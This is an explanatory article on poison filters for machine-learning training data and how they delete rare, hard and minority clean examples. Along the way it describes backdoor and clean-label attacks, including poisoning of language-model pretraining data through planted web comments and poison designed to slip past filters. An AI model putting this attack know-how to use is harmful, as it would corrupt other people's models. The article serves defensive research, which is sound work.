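# How filters for poisoned training data remove rare, hard and minority examples

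## Poisoned training data and the filters that remove it

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of the examples from which a machine-learning model learns. An attacker can change a model's behavior without access to the finished model by planting examples in the data that its developers collect. One common defense is a poison filter, which scores training examples for suspicion and deletes the most suspicious before or during training. The older name for this is data sanitization. Most filters look for unusual examples, but many legitimate examples are also unusual. A filter that deletes an attacker's images may also delete the few photographs of a rare traffic sign. The value of the defense therefore depends partly on how much legitimate data it removes and whose data that is.

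NIST (2025), the US standards institute, dates the first known data poisoning attack to 2006. The target was software that generated signatures for computer worms. NIST also lists incidents outside the laboratory. In 2016, Twitter users poisoned Microsoft's chatbot Tay in less than a day, and at about the same time spammers sent millions of emails to try to corrupt the classifier behind Gmail's spam filter.

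Large language models have made the problem more pressing, because so much of their training text comes from the open web. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters and found that 250 planted documents were enough to make any of them produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. For the largest model, that was 0.00016% of the training text. Getting poisoned documents into the training data also looks feasible. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, simulated an attacker who posts in public comment sections. They estimated that about 0.13% of attempted injections would survive crawling, text extraction and the usual quality filters. At such rates an attacker would need to try between 100,000 and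 a million pages to get 250 documents through, which automated commenting could do. Quality filters are designed to remove bad writing and spam, and Graf and colleagues found that they treated planted comments much like natural ones, so removing poison takes a filter built for the purpose.

### What attackers want, and what they do to labels

Attacks differ first in their goal. An indiscriminate attack makes the model worse overall. The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) gives "untargeted" and "availability" as other names for it. In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) raised a spam classifier's error from 3% to 24% by adding 3% poisoned data, with filters in place. Routine testing at least reveals damage on that scale.

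A targeted attack changes the model's answer on one input, or a handful, and leaves its other answers alone. *Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* (Peri, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of an attacker who wants a classifier to label one photograph of an airplane as a frog. In a method called feature collision, the attacker slightly alters ordinary frog pictures so that they still look like frogs, but the network's representation of each one (the vector of internal activations it computes for an input) lands close to that of the airplane. Training then shifts the boundary between the two classes to keep the altered frogs on the frog side, which puts the airplane on that side too. A stronger related method, gradient matching, alters the pictures so that their gradients (the directions in which they push the model's parameters during training) match the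 gradient that the target would produce if it had the wrong label.

In a backdoor attack, the attacker plants a behavior that appears only when the input contains a trigger. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) repeats the standard example from earlier work, in which the training data includes stop signs with a special sticker, labeled "speed limit". A model trained on them classifies ordinary stop signs correctly but misclassifies any stop sign with the sticker. Backdoor attacks also need few poisoned examples. In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) used CIFAR-10, a benchmark with 50,000 small training images in ten equal classes. With 250 poisoned images, they got a model to misclassify about 90% of test images containing the trigger, while its accuracy on normal images stayed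 at 92–93%, the same as an unpoisoned model's.

The second difference is whether the planted examples are labeled correctly. In a dirty-label attack, such as the one with the stop signs, the attacker gives them wrong labels. In a clean-label attack, such as the one with the frogs, the attacker changes only the inputs and the labels stay correct. Clean-label attacks suit cases where somebody else does the labeling. NIST's example is malware detection, where an attacker can submit files but antivirus tools label them. Clean-label backdoors usually need more poisoned examples, but people find them very hard to spot. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which 48 professional annotators missed over 86% of poisons that had altered inputs and correct labels. Visual inspection is therefore not enough, even for datasets small enough to inspect.

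### How the common filters work

In the general method that Koh and colleagues describe, the defender computes a summary of the whole dataset, including any poison, scores each example by how badly it fits that summary, and discards those beyond a threshold. The defender often sets the threshold to remove a fixed share, such as the most anomalous 5% of each class. The number or fraction that the defender sets is the removal budget, and a filter with a fixed budget removes its full budget of examples even if the dataset contains no poison. Defenders reason that poison closely resembling clean data would hardly change the model, so an attacker has to plant something different.

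Tran and colleagues' spectral signatures method takes the representations of all examples in a class and finds the direction along which they vary most. It scores each example by its squared distance from the class average along that direction. The defender removes the highest-scoring examples, 1.5 times as many as the assumed number of poisoned examples, and retrains the model from scratch on the rest.

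Chen and colleagues developed activation clustering, which splits each class into two groups according to the activations in the network's last hidden layer. They found that clean classes tended to split into roughly equal halves, while poisoned examples formed a small, separate group. The version of the filter that needs the least computation therefore deletes the smaller group if it is small enough to be the poisoned share of the class.

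Deep k-NN, from Peri and colleagues, compares each example's label with the labels of its *k* nearest neighbors in representation space. It deletes the example if its label is not the most common one among those neighbors. The poisoned frogs lie among airplanes in that space, so the filter deletes them as long as *k* is large enough for airplanes to outnumber frogs among their neighbors.

Loss-based filters are the simplest. The defender trains a model on all the data, then deletes the examples with the highest loss, which measures how far the model's prediction is from the given label.

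EPIC (Effective Poison Identification), described in *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman, 2022), filters the data during training. The model first trains normally for a few passes over the data. EPIC then uses gradients to pick a set of central examples from each class and assigns every example in the class to the nearest of these. It drops any central example that has no others assigned to it, since that example is isolated in gradient space. EPIC repeats this procedure every few passes, so the deletions accumulate.

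Some defenses instead assume that poison is unusually easy to learn, and others compare the data with a small set of verified examples. The score-and-delete approach is still in use, though. *TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) ranks image-text pairs by six measures of oddity and looks for examples near the top of several rankings. One reason it gives for not trusting a single measure is that harmless rare examples can also get extreme scores.

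### Four kinds of clean data at risk

Here, a clean example is one that no attacker has added or altered, whether or not its label is correct. Four kinds of clean example are atypical enough that a filter may remove them.

The first is the long-tail class, which has far fewer examples than the largest classes, such as a rare traffic sign in driving data. *RPP* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) also mentions medical datasets, where healthy samples may outnumber cancer cases by more than 1,000 to 1. The usual measure of this imbalance is the imbalance ratio, ρ, which is the size of the largest class divided by the size of the smallest. A dataset with 5,000 images in its largest class and 50 in its smallest has ρ = 100.

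A minority subgroup is a small part of a class that shares an attribute unusual for that class. The class itself may be large. Researchers often study minority subgroups with Waterbirds, a set of 4,795 training images in which most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land. Waterbirds on land are the smallest subgroup. *Like Oil and Water* (Panaitescu-Liess, Huang and colleagues, 2025) defines a group as a combination of class and attribute, and counts it as a minority if it has far fewer examples than the average group. The paper doesn't give a threshold for "far fewer".

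Hard examples have correct labels, but the model learns them late, with high loss, or only by memorizing them. One might be a photo of a truck taken from directly behind, with a tree hiding half of it. Such pictures may still be useful for training, since NIST cites a theoretical result by Vitaly Feldman that near-optimal accuracy on new data requires memorizing some training labels.

Other examples are benign but mislabeled through ordinary error, as when an annotator labels a picture of a cat "dog". Deep k-NN should delete this picture, as it would a poison, because the label doesn't match the picture's neighbors, which are cats.

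These categories overlap a good deal. Waterbirds on land, for example, are a minority subgroup, and most of them are also hard. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues ran a procedure that flags whatever a deliberately restrained first model gets wrong. On a Waterbirds training set that also contained a backdoor, it flagged 94.6% of the waterbirds on land and 5.0% of the birds on their usual backgrounds. It flagged 36.9% of the landbirds on water, a subgroup more than three times as large as the waterbirds on land. Rarity and difficulty are still distinct, since a rare traffic sign with a distinctive shape might be easy to learn, and a class with thousands of pictures will include some hard ones. Mislabeled examples also overlap with poison. An annotator who labels a cat "dog" by mistake and an attacker who does it on purpose can produce the same file.

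### Measuring what a filter removes

Suppose a dataset has 50,000 examples, 500 of them poison, and a filter with a removal budget of 1,000 catches 400 of the poisons.

| | Poison | Clean | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Removed | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |
| Kept | 100 | 48,900 | 49,000 |
| Total | 500 | 49,500 | 50,000 |

Recall, also called the true positive rate, is the share of poisons that the filter removes, here 400 of 500, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of clean examples that the filter removes, 600 of 49,500, or 1.2%. Removal precision is the share of removed examples that are poison, 400 of 1,000, or 40%. The false discovery rate is one minus removal precision, or 60%.

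Some papers confuse the last two error rates. Han and colleagues, for example, report a "false-positive rate among removed examples", meaning the benign share of what the filter removed, which is the false discovery rate. Against one version of gradient matching on CIFAR-10, their filter removed 844.3 images on average, of which 482.1 were poison. The false discovery rate is therefore 43%, while the false positive rate is 0.7%. A reader who mistook the 43% for the false positive rate would think the filter had removed almost half of the clean data.

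Precision also depends heavily on how much of the dataset is poisoned. TraceGuard averages 98.4% recall at a false positive rate of 5.4%. On the dataset in the table, those rates would mean deleting 492 poisons and about 2,670 clean examples, a precision of 16%. If a tenth of the same dataset were poisoned, the same rates would give a precision of 67%. Precision figures from experiments with different proportions of poison are therefore not directly comparable.

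Recall also has a weakness, because it counts all poisons equally. Yang and colleagues found that when a network was trained from scratch on data with gradient-matching poisons, only about 8% of the poisons were responsible for the attack's success. A filter could in principle miss most of the poisons and still stop the attack, so researchers also retrain the model on the filtered data and measure the attack success rate, which is how often the attacker's intended misclassification occurs. This rate is a share of test inputs carrying the trigger for a backdoor, but a share of trials for a targeted attack with one target, which can make it coarse. Han and colleagues used 20 trials per setting, so a single success changes the rate by five percentage points.

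Researchers usually measure how much a filter harms a model by clean accuracy, the accuracy on test inputs without a trigger. The review *SoK* (2025) treats clean accuracy as a standard counterpart to attack success. Large groups dominate this average, so a model can become much less accurate on a small group while its clean accuracy barely changes. Worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the subgroup where the model does worst, shows that loss.

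The false positive rate hides losses in small groups in the same way. Suppose 300 of the 600 clean examples lost in the table came from a rare class with 500 members. The overall rate would still be 1.2%, but the class would have lost 60% of its data. Detecting such losses requires a separate removal rate for each class or subgroup, which Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues report.

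## Why outlier scores mistake rare clean data for poison

Han and colleagues observe that poison filters that start with no information about which examples are genuine tend to discard a lot of clean data to catch the poison. Why this happens and which clean data is at risk both depend on the filter.

### Spectral signatures

The spectral signatures filter scores each example along the direction in which its class varies most. A small group of examples far enough from the rest can determine that direction. Suppose a fraction π of a class forms such a group, and the group's average representation differs from the average of the other examples by a vector Δ. Suppose also that the representations within each of the two groups have variance σ² in every direction.

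The average of the whole class then lies πΔ away from the main group's average, in the direction of the small group. Measured from the class average, the small group's center is at (1 − π)Δ and the main group's center is at −πΔ. Weighting each group by its share gives the covariance matrix of the class, which describes its spread in every direction:

σ²I + π(1 − π)²ΔΔᵀ + (1 − π)π²ΔΔᵀ = σ²I + π(1 − π)ΔΔᵀ

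Here I is the identity matrix, and σ²I is the ordinary scatter. The term with ΔΔᵀ adds variance only along Δ, so the class varies most along the line between the two groups. The filter's score is the squared distance from the class average along that line. With ‖Δ‖ for the length of Δ, the expected scores are:

- small group: (1 − π)²‖Δ‖² + σ²
- all other examples: π²‖Δ‖² + σ²

Tran and colleagues use a more general version of this covariance formula to prove that their filter works when poison lies far enough from clean data. But the scores depend only on a group's share of the data and its distance from the rest, so a clean minority gets the same scores as poison with the same share and distance.

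A group that makes up 3% of its class and lies 6σ from the rest has an expected score of 34.9σ², against 1.03σ² for the other examples. If the class has 5,000 examples and the defender expects up to 250 poisons, the filter removes 1.5 times that number, or 375 examples. If the scatter is normally distributed, these would include all 150 members of the group and about 225 ordinary examples. The filter would delete the 150 whether they were an attacker's images or genuine photographs of waterbirds on land.

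This filter is more likely to remove a minority subgroup whose members share an attribute than hard examples that are each unusual in their own way. A group adds π(1 − π)‖Δ‖² to the variance along its own direction, which comes to 1.05σ² for the 150 examples above. A single unusual image at the same distance would add only 0.007σ², too little to determine the direction of greatest variation.

Tran and colleagues' algorithm also runs on every class, because the defender doesn't know which one the attacker has chosen. All the examples it removes from the other classes are therefore clean.

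A clean minority can also shield the poison. Suppose that the class of 5,000 contains 250 poisons (5%) at a distance of 6σ from the typical examples, and a clean minority of 150 (3%) at a distance of 10σ. Suppose too that the two displacements are at right angles. The poison then adds 1.71σ² to the variance along its own direction, while the minority adds 2.91σ² along its direction. The top direction of the class points almost exactly at the minority, about four degrees off. With the same budget of 375 and normally distributed scatter, the filter gives these results:

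| Group | Examples | Distance from typical examples | Expected squared score | Removed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Typical | 4,600 | – | 1.08σ² | about 203 |
| Poison | 250 | 6σ | 1.52σ² | about 22 |
| Clean minority | 150 | 10σ | 95.0σ² | 150 |

The filter deletes every minority example and misses more than 90% of the poison. The poison is quite far from the typical examples, but not in the direction that the filter checks. A second pass would probably find it, because the deleted minority would no longer dominate the variance.

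In real representations, unlike in this model, the direction of greatest variation need not come from a distinct subgroup. Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021) found in *SPECTRE* that on CIFAR-10 it often came from natural variation among clean images, while the poison differed from them in a direction with little variance. In tests with a one-pixel trigger, the spectral filter removed clean images instead of poison when the attacker planted between 64 and 256 images. The retrained model was then more vulnerable to the trigger than a model trained with no filter, probably because poison made up a larger share of the remaining data.

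SPECTRE addresses this by whitening the representations. It estimates the mean and covariance of the clean data, using statistical methods that resist contamination, and rescales the representations so that clean data varies equally in every direction. Ordinary variation then no longer hides the poison. But whitening would protect the minority in the table only if the estimate of clean variation included it. The estimator is designed to discount small outlying groups, and this minority is both smaller and farther out than the poison.

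Tran and colleagues' filter still did well in their experiments because, by their own measurements, the poison outweighed the natural variation in both the bird and cat classes. Adding backdoored planes to the bird class raised the largest singular value of the representations, a measure of spread along the top direction, from 1,194 to 1,613. Adding backdoored cars to the cat class raised it from 1,017 to 1,884.

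Tran and colleagues also tested a more varied class, made by merging cats and dogs into "pets". The filter removed every poisoned example from this class in all eight trials. But cats and dogs are equally common in CIFAR-10, so π = 0.5 and both groups have the same expected score, 0.25‖Δ‖² + σ². The experiment shows that the filter can remove poison from a varied class, but not what happens to a clean group that makes up 3% of its class. They also did not report which pets the filter deleted.

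### Activation clustering

Chen and colleagues reduce the activations of each class to ten dimensions and divide them with 2-means clustering. This algorithm looks for the two clusters with the smallest total squared distance between examples and their cluster centers. It always produces two clusters, even if the class contains no poison.

A small, distant group is likely to get its own cluster. For the group at 3% and 6σ, separating it from the rest lowers the average squared distance by 1.05σ², while splitting the main group in half would lower it by only about 0.64σ². In the class with both poison and a minority, separating the minority lowers the average by 2.91σ², compared with 1.71σ² for separating the poison. Activation clustering would therefore make the same mistake as the spectral filter, putting the minority in the small cluster and leaving the poison with the typical examples.

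Chen and colleagues knew that clustering would also split a clean class in two, so they proposed three tests to decide whether a cluster is poison.

The size test takes the least computation. It flags the smaller cluster as poisoned if it is small enough to be the poisoned share of the class. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the most uneven split of a clean class was 70/30, so a limit of 15% or 20% would have cleared every clean class. But the test would flag a clean minority that made up 3% of a class, because it is small.

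The silhouette test measures how much closer examples lie to their own cluster than to the other one. Chen and colleagues suggest treating a class as poisoned if its score exceeds a threshold between 0.10 and 0.15. Their clean classes all scored 0.11 or less and most of their poisoned classes scored 0.15 or more, but two poisoned classes scored 0.10 and 0.09. The test did worse in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022), which applied it to backdoors found in models that nobody had poisoned. Sets of only clean images often scored as high as sets that included images with triggers, and many scored higher. A high score only means that a class has two distinct parts, and a clean minority can be one of them.

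In the reclassification test, the defender trains a new model without the suspect cluster and then uses it to classify that cluster. The model should give most examples in a clean cluster their existing labels, but assign most examples in a poisoned cluster to the class from which the attacker took the images. The score is the number of examples assigned to their existing label divided by the number assigned to the most common other class. The defender treats the cluster as clean if the score is above 1. This was the most reliable test in Chen and colleagues' experiments, where clean clusters scored at least 3.5 and poisoned ones at most 0.13.

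This test is also the fairest of the three to rare data, because a small, distinct cluster can still pass. For example, a model trained only on common styles of handwriting might still recognize characters in a rare style. But the test requires a model trained without the cluster to recognize a group it has never seen. Suppose the suspect cluster contains all the waterbirds on land. A model trained without them would see land almost exclusively behind landbirds, so it would probably classify the missing waterbirds as landbirds. The cluster would then look like landbird images that an attacker had relabeled.

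Chen and colleagues tested classes made up of several natural categories. They merged the handwritten digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class and poisoned it with images of 6s, or with a mixture of 4s, 5s and 6s. They also poisoned a class of traffic warning signs that included pedestrian crossings, merging lanes and road dips. In each case, clustering separated poison from clean data with at least 99.9% accuracy and did not split the class along its natural categories.

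One suggested explanation is that a network learns only the distinctions it needs. Since 7s and 8s had the same label, the network never had to tell them apart, and their activations stayed close together. But it had to distinguish 6s from the merged class, and a poisoned 6 still looks like a 6 to the network.

This explanation is plausible, but it implies that some minorities are at risk of removal. The network does have to distinguish waterbirds from landbirds, and a waterbird on land has features of both. Its activations may therefore lie between the two classes or among the landbirds, just like those of a mislabeled landbird. The merged digits were also roughly equal in number, so the experiment did not test a small group.

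Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues found more direct evidence when they studied GEORGE, a method that clusters the representations within each class to find neglected subgroups, so that training can give them more weight. In a backdoored version of the Waterbirds dataset, the smallest cluster contained 98.5% of the poisons and 93.4% of the waterbirds on land, but only 12.5% of the birds on their usual backgrounds. Activation clustering, which is meant to delete the small cluster, would remove much the same examples that GEORGE is meant to help.

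### Deep k-NN

Deep k-NN compares each example's label with the most common label among its *k* nearest neighbors. Poisons sit close together, so *k* has to be large enough that a poison's neighbors aren't mostly other poisons with the same label. Peri and colleagues found that *k* should be more than twice the number of poisons. The defender doesn't know that number, so they recommend setting *k* to between one and two times the size of the largest class. They used 5,000 in one of their CIFAR-10 experiments.

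A small class has too few members to win the vote under this rule. Suppose the largest class has 5,000 examples, *k* is 5,000, and a rare class has 50 members. Each member has at most 49 neighbors with its own label, so at least 4,951 of the 5,000 votes come from other classes. If the dataset has ten classes, at least one of the other nine must receive 551 or more votes. The filter will therefore delete all 50 members of the rare class, even if every label is correct and the network separates the class perfectly from the others.

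Less extreme imbalance can cause the same problem. If all the neighbors from outside an example's class belong to a single other class, the example loses the vote whenever its own class has 2,500 or fewer members. How many examples this removes depends on how the classes are arranged in representation space. Peri and colleagues recognized that imbalance was a problem and advise copying examples from small classes before running the filter, until all classes are the same size.

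Lowering *k* would protect rare classes but make it easier for poisons to outvote the clean examples around them. If an attacker targets a rare class, the filter may delete the class's clean examples and still keep the poisons. *Bullseye Polytope* (2020), which introduced a stronger attack related to feature collision, found that the poisons usually passed Deep k-NN when they outnumbered the clean examples in the target's true class. In another of its tests, the filter stopped the attack completely only when *k* was above 150, and most of the examples it deleted at that setting were clean.

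Members of large classes can lose the vote too. If the network places a waterbird shown on land among the landbirds, most of its neighbors will have a different label, even though its own is correct. Deep k-NN uses this pattern to identify poisoned frogs among airplanes. A hard example near the boundary between two classes has the same problem, though it may survive if enough of its neighbors share its label.

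### Loss and gradient isolation

Loss-based filters delete whatever the model finds hardest to fit. Examples with few similar neighbors are hard to fit because of how training works. At each step, training adjusts the model's parameters to lower the average loss over many examples. If gᵢ is the gradient of example *i*, *n* is the number of examples and η is the size of the step, then a small step changes the loss of example *i* by about

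−(η/n) Σⱼ gᵢ · gⱼ

where the sum runs over all examples *j*. Another example with a similar gradient makes the product gᵢ · gⱼ positive, which lowers the loss of example *i*. An example with an opposing gradient raises it.

Thousands of similar pictures help the model classify a typical landbird on land, but only a few help it classify a waterbird on land. The many landbirds on land also train the model to associate land with landbirds, which raises the waterbird's loss. The model may fit the waterbird picture only late in training, by memorizing it. Something similar happens with a mislabeled cat, because all the correctly labeled cats train the model to predict "cat" instead of the wrong label.

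A small amount of poison can be as hard to fit as rare clean data. In Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues' experiment, the restrained model that flagged most of the waterbirds on land also flagged 98.5% of the poisons. But high loss doesn't reliably identify poison. Yang and colleagues trained on data with gradient-matching poisons and tried dropping the examples with the highest loss, or those on which the model was least confident. This removed more clean data than EPIC did and failed to eliminate the poisons that made the attack work. Those poisons could lie well inside a class and have unremarkable losses at different stages of training.

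EPIC looks for isolated gradients instead. Yang and colleagues reason that effective poisons start as different pictures and their gradients move toward the target's along different paths, so each poison's gradient soon differs from those of its class and those of the other poisons. Hard clean examples can also have isolated gradients. To save computation, EPIC uses only the gradient at the network's last layer, which depends on the difference between the model's prediction and the label. That gradient is close to zero for any example the model has learned, so well-learned examples cluster together. Examples the model still gets wrong have large gradients, and those it gets wrong in unusual ways have few others nearby.

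The published algorithm also has a problem with rare classes, because it picks the same number of central examples from every class, whatever its size. Suppose a dataset has 20,000 examples in ten classes, and the defender sets the total number of central examples at 10% of the data, the lowest setting that Yang and colleagues tested. Each class then gets 200 central examples. In a class of 250, only 50 examples are left to assign to the central ones, so at least 150 central examples have no others assigned to them, and EPIC deletes these on its first pass. In a class of 200, every example is central, and EPIC deletes the whole class unless some examples have identical gradients. Making the number proportional to class size would fix this, but EPIC could still delete isolated examples in large classes.

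Yang and colleagues prove that training with EPIC stays close to training on the full data, as long as the deletions barely change the overall gradient. This guarantee does little to protect rare data. A small group contributes little to the overall gradient, so EPIC could delete the whole group and still meet the condition.

### Looking for examples that are too easy

Some defenses assume the opposite, that a model learns poison unusually fast. This also follows from the formula for the change in loss. If an attacker plants thousands of images with the same trigger and the same label, their gradients point in similar directions, so training on one lowers the loss on the others. The trigger is also a much simpler cue than the shape of a bird or a truck.

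*Anti-Backdoor Learning* (Li, Koren and colleagues, 2021) measured this effect with nine attacks on CIFAR-10, each poisoning 10% of the data. For all nine, the average loss fell faster on poisoned images than on clean ones. For six, the average loss on poisoned images was almost zero after two passes through the data.

Simply deleting low-loss examples does not work well, however. Li and colleagues point out that some poisons keep a high loss, and that certain attacks succeed with only 50 or 100 poisons, so a filter that misses a few may not stop them. After about 20 passes through the training data, many clean examples also have a low loss.

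Their method therefore tries to widen the gap. For the first 20 passes, whenever the loss on an example falls below 0.5, training pushes it back up. The loss on clean examples stays around that level, while the loss on strongly poisoned ones still tends to fall below it. The method then isolates the 1% of examples with the lowest loss. For the remaining 80 passes, it trains normally on everything else and raises the loss on the isolated examples, so that the model unlearns the connection between the trigger and the label. Isolating a clean example is therefore worse than deleting it, because training pushes the model away from the example's correct label.

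The clean examples at risk here are the easiest ones, which might be near-duplicates or product photos that share a plain background and a logo. A cue that reliably accompanies one label works much like a trigger, even if nobody planted it. Li and colleagues suggest that their method performed poorly against two attacks because the triggers blended into the background and resembled patterns in clean images. On three datasets with no poison, the full procedure lowered accuracy by 0.7 to 1.6 percentage points.

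HARVEY, a more recent method from Zhao and Wressnegger's *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2025), puts a different set of clean examples at risk. It trains a model to be as backdoored as possible, then uses that model to find the poison. It starts by treating the half of the data with the lowest loss as suspect. Over several rounds, it trains a model to learn the suspect examples and unlearn the others, then uses that model to update which examples are suspect.

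The final model is so biased toward the attacker's chosen class that it also fits ordinary members of that class easily, so most of the class's clean examples become suspects. Zhao and Wressnegger found that discarding all the suspects led to low accuracy, so they added a step to HARVEY in which an earlier, less biased model picks out the clean ones. Even with this step, about a third of the examples HARVEY discarded on CIFAR-10 were clean, on average.

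Filters that remove the easiest examples should do less harm to minority subgroups. On Waterbirds, the easiest pictures show birds on their usual backgrounds, so a filter that removed some of those would keep the pictures of waterbirds on land. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues also expect these defenses to avoid the harm they found with EPIC. But they doubt the defenses would work against realistic attacks, because poison is hard to learn when an attacker can plant only a few examples.

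Other measurements support part of this objection. *BackdoorBench* (2024), a large comparison of attacks and defenses, found that models usually learned poison faster than clean data, and that the gap grew with the amount of poison and the strength of the attack. But in some cases with BadNets, an attack that stamps a small fixed pattern on each poisoned image, the loss on the poison was no lower than on clean data.

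A defender who doesn't know how much poison to expect therefore can't tell whether it will be unusually hard or unusually easy to learn. Using both kinds of filter would cover more attacks, but could also remove clean examples at both extremes.

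## Whether poison and rare data can be told apart in principle

The mistakes described so far come from particular scores, and a better score might avoid some of them. Three theoretical arguments suggest limits on how well any score could do, but they cover different attacks, and one is weaker evidence against filters than it first appears.

### Poison with a higher loss than any clean group

Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues consider a dataset with two classes and one two-valued attribute, such as waterbirds and landbirds on land or water, which makes four groups. The attacker flips the labels of examples from one group. A model's probabilities for the two classes add to 1, so if it gives the correct label an average probability of *p* on some group, it gives the flipped label an average of 1 − *p*.

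Suppose the averages for the four groups are 0.95, 0.90, 0.70 and 0.45. Poison from the first group, where the model's confidence is highest, then has an average of 0.05, which is lower than that of any clean group, including the minority at 0.45.

Lemma 4.1 in their paper states this in general, assuming that the model is more confident on its best group than on any poison. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that attackers can usually plant only a few examples. The assumption requires the highest and lowest group averages to add up to more than 1, so it fails when a minority group is very hard. If the average for waterbirds on land were only 0.03, they would score lower than the poison at 0.05.

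Theorem 4.2 moves from averages to individual examples. It assumes that the model's probabilities for a random poison and a random clean example are independent and have the same variance, σ². Their means are μₚ for poison and μ꜀ for the clean group. For any ε between 0 and 1, the poison has the higher loss with probability above 1 − ε as long as

σ ≤ √(1/√(1 − ε) − 1) · (μ꜀ − μₚ)/2

The proof puts a cutoff halfway between the two means and bounds the chance that either example falls on the wrong side. In the example above, the gap between poison and minority is 0.40, so σ must be at most 0.046 for a 90% guarantee. Few hard groups would be that uniform, since a model usually gets some of their members right and others badly wrong. The result covers only plain label flipping. If the attacker adds a trigger or alters pixels, the poison no longer looks like the clean group it came from, and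 the two probabilities need not add up to 1.

Where the theorem applies, methods that try to help minorities by giving high-loss examples more weight can also give more weight to poison. Just Train Twice, whose restrained first model flagged most of the waterbirds on land, repeats the flagged examples many times in a second round of training. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues ran it on CelebA, a set of face photographs that the model sorts into blond and not blond. A backdoor succeeded 97.7% of the time, compared with 0.3% when they kept the poison out of the repeated examples.

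Under the same theorem's conditions, a random poison has a higher loss than a random example from any clean group with probability above 1 − ε. This probability, known as AUROC, is a standard measure of a detector, on which guessing scores 50% and a perfect detector 100%. A defender could therefore delete everything above a high loss cutoff, removing the poison and keeping most of the minority. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues conclude that loss cutoffs can't separate poison from minority examples. This is right for a method that amplifies everything above the cutoff, but it doesn't follow for one that deletes it.

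Their case against filters therefore rests on the measured overlap between poison and rare examples. EPIC removed poison and images of waterbirds on land at similar rates in each round, so no stopping point would have removed most of the poison and kept most of those images. This is strong evidence against EPIC's score, but it doesn't rule out a better one.

### Triggers as ordinary features

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue more broadly in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that a trigger is a pattern a model learns to associate with a label, just as any useful natural feature is. They pasted computer-generated hats onto cat pictures in ImageNet, a large photo collection, without changing the labels. The trained model was then biased toward "cat" when a hat appeared in other pictures. In a second demonstration, they left the training data unchanged. Adding a tennis ball to a test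 photo was enough to make an ImageNet model answer "tennis ball".

A dataset could also contain many cats in hats without anyone having poisoned it. If an attacker and an honest photographer could produce the same dataset, a filter that sees only the data has to treat both cases the same way. Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that every defense must assume something about the clean data or about the attack. Spectral signatures and activation clustering, for instance, assume that poison lies apart from clean data in representation space, and an attacker who knows this can design poison that lies close to the clean data.

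Certified defenses guarantee that no attack below a certain size can succeed. Khaddaj and colleagues point out that these defenses assume a model can do well using only features that appear in more examples than the attacker could plant. They consider this unrealistic, because many useful features are rare. The guarantee also limits what a model can learn from rare data, because if no 50 added examples can change the model's answer, 50 genuine ones can't either.

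Khaddaj and colleagues argue from examples, but *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024) proves a related theorem. It considers a defender who knows the exact distribution of clean data and must decide whether a dataset contains a backdoor. If the number of possible examples is infinite, every detector does no better than guessing for at least one combination of clean data and attack.

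If the number of possible examples is finite, detection requires a minimum amount of data. Pichler and colleagues calculated this minimum for an error rate of 10%, assuming that poisoned and clean data hardly overlap (a total variation distance of at least 0.999, where 1 means no overlap). It is 10³⁶⁹⁷ examples for images of CIFAR-10's size and a billion for Adult, a census table with fewer than 49,000 rows.

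Such different distributions are hard to tell apart because an attacker could draw all the poison from a tiny, randomly chosen share of the possible clean examples. Each poisoned example would be one that clean data might contain, so only repeated examples would reveal the pattern. There are so many possible images that repeats would almost never occur.

The theorem describes the worst case over all conceivable data and attacks, and Pichler and colleagues accept that detection can work in specific settings. But collecting more trusted clean examples can't produce a detector that works against every attack, because the bound doesn't depend on how many there are.

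Khaddaj and colleagues add the assumption that the trigger is stronger than every other feature that appears in equally many examples. To measure a feature's strength, they train many models on random subsets of the data and test each one on examples that have the feature but lie outside its subset. Let *g*(*k*) be how strongly the models favor those examples' labels, on average, when the subset contains exactly *k* examples with the feature. The feature's strength at *k* is *g*(*k* + 1) − *g*(*k*), the effect of adding one more such example. They argue that if a natural feature were stronger than the trigger, it would make a better trigger, and a defense would have no reason to pick out the attacker's instead.

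The method uses a linear approximation to estimate how each training example affects the model's output on every other example. If the approximation's error is small enough compared with how much stronger the trigger is than any other feature, the poisoned examples are guaranteed to be exactly the group whose members most increase the model's confidence in one another's labels. A defender who knew the size of this group and could find it would delete all the poison and no clean data.

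In practice the defender doesn't know the size, and finding the group exactly is computationally intractable. Khaddaj and colleagues therefore searched approximately and usually deleted the 10% of examples with the highest scores. In eight backdoor experiments on CIFAR-10, this raised accuracy on images with the trigger to between 83% and 85% and lowered accuracy on clean images by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points. In three of the eight, only 1.5% of the data was poisoned, so at least 85% of what they deleted was clean. Each experiment also required training 100,000 models.

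The assumption failed in one experiment with 5% poison. Subsets containing half of the data had so many poisoned examples that adding one more made no difference, so the trigger's measured strength was about zero. Using smaller subsets fixed this, but a defender who didn't already know which examples were poisoned would have had trouble noticing the problem.

A more basic difficulty is that the method could mistake rare data for poison. Khaddaj and colleagues give a rare dog breed as an example of a strong feature, because one more photograph of it quickly improves accuracy on that breed. If the breed were a stronger feature than a weak trigger, the method would select the dog photographs instead of the poisoned images. Tests on CIFAR-10 don't measure how often this would happen, because its classes are equal in size.

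### Attacks on a small group

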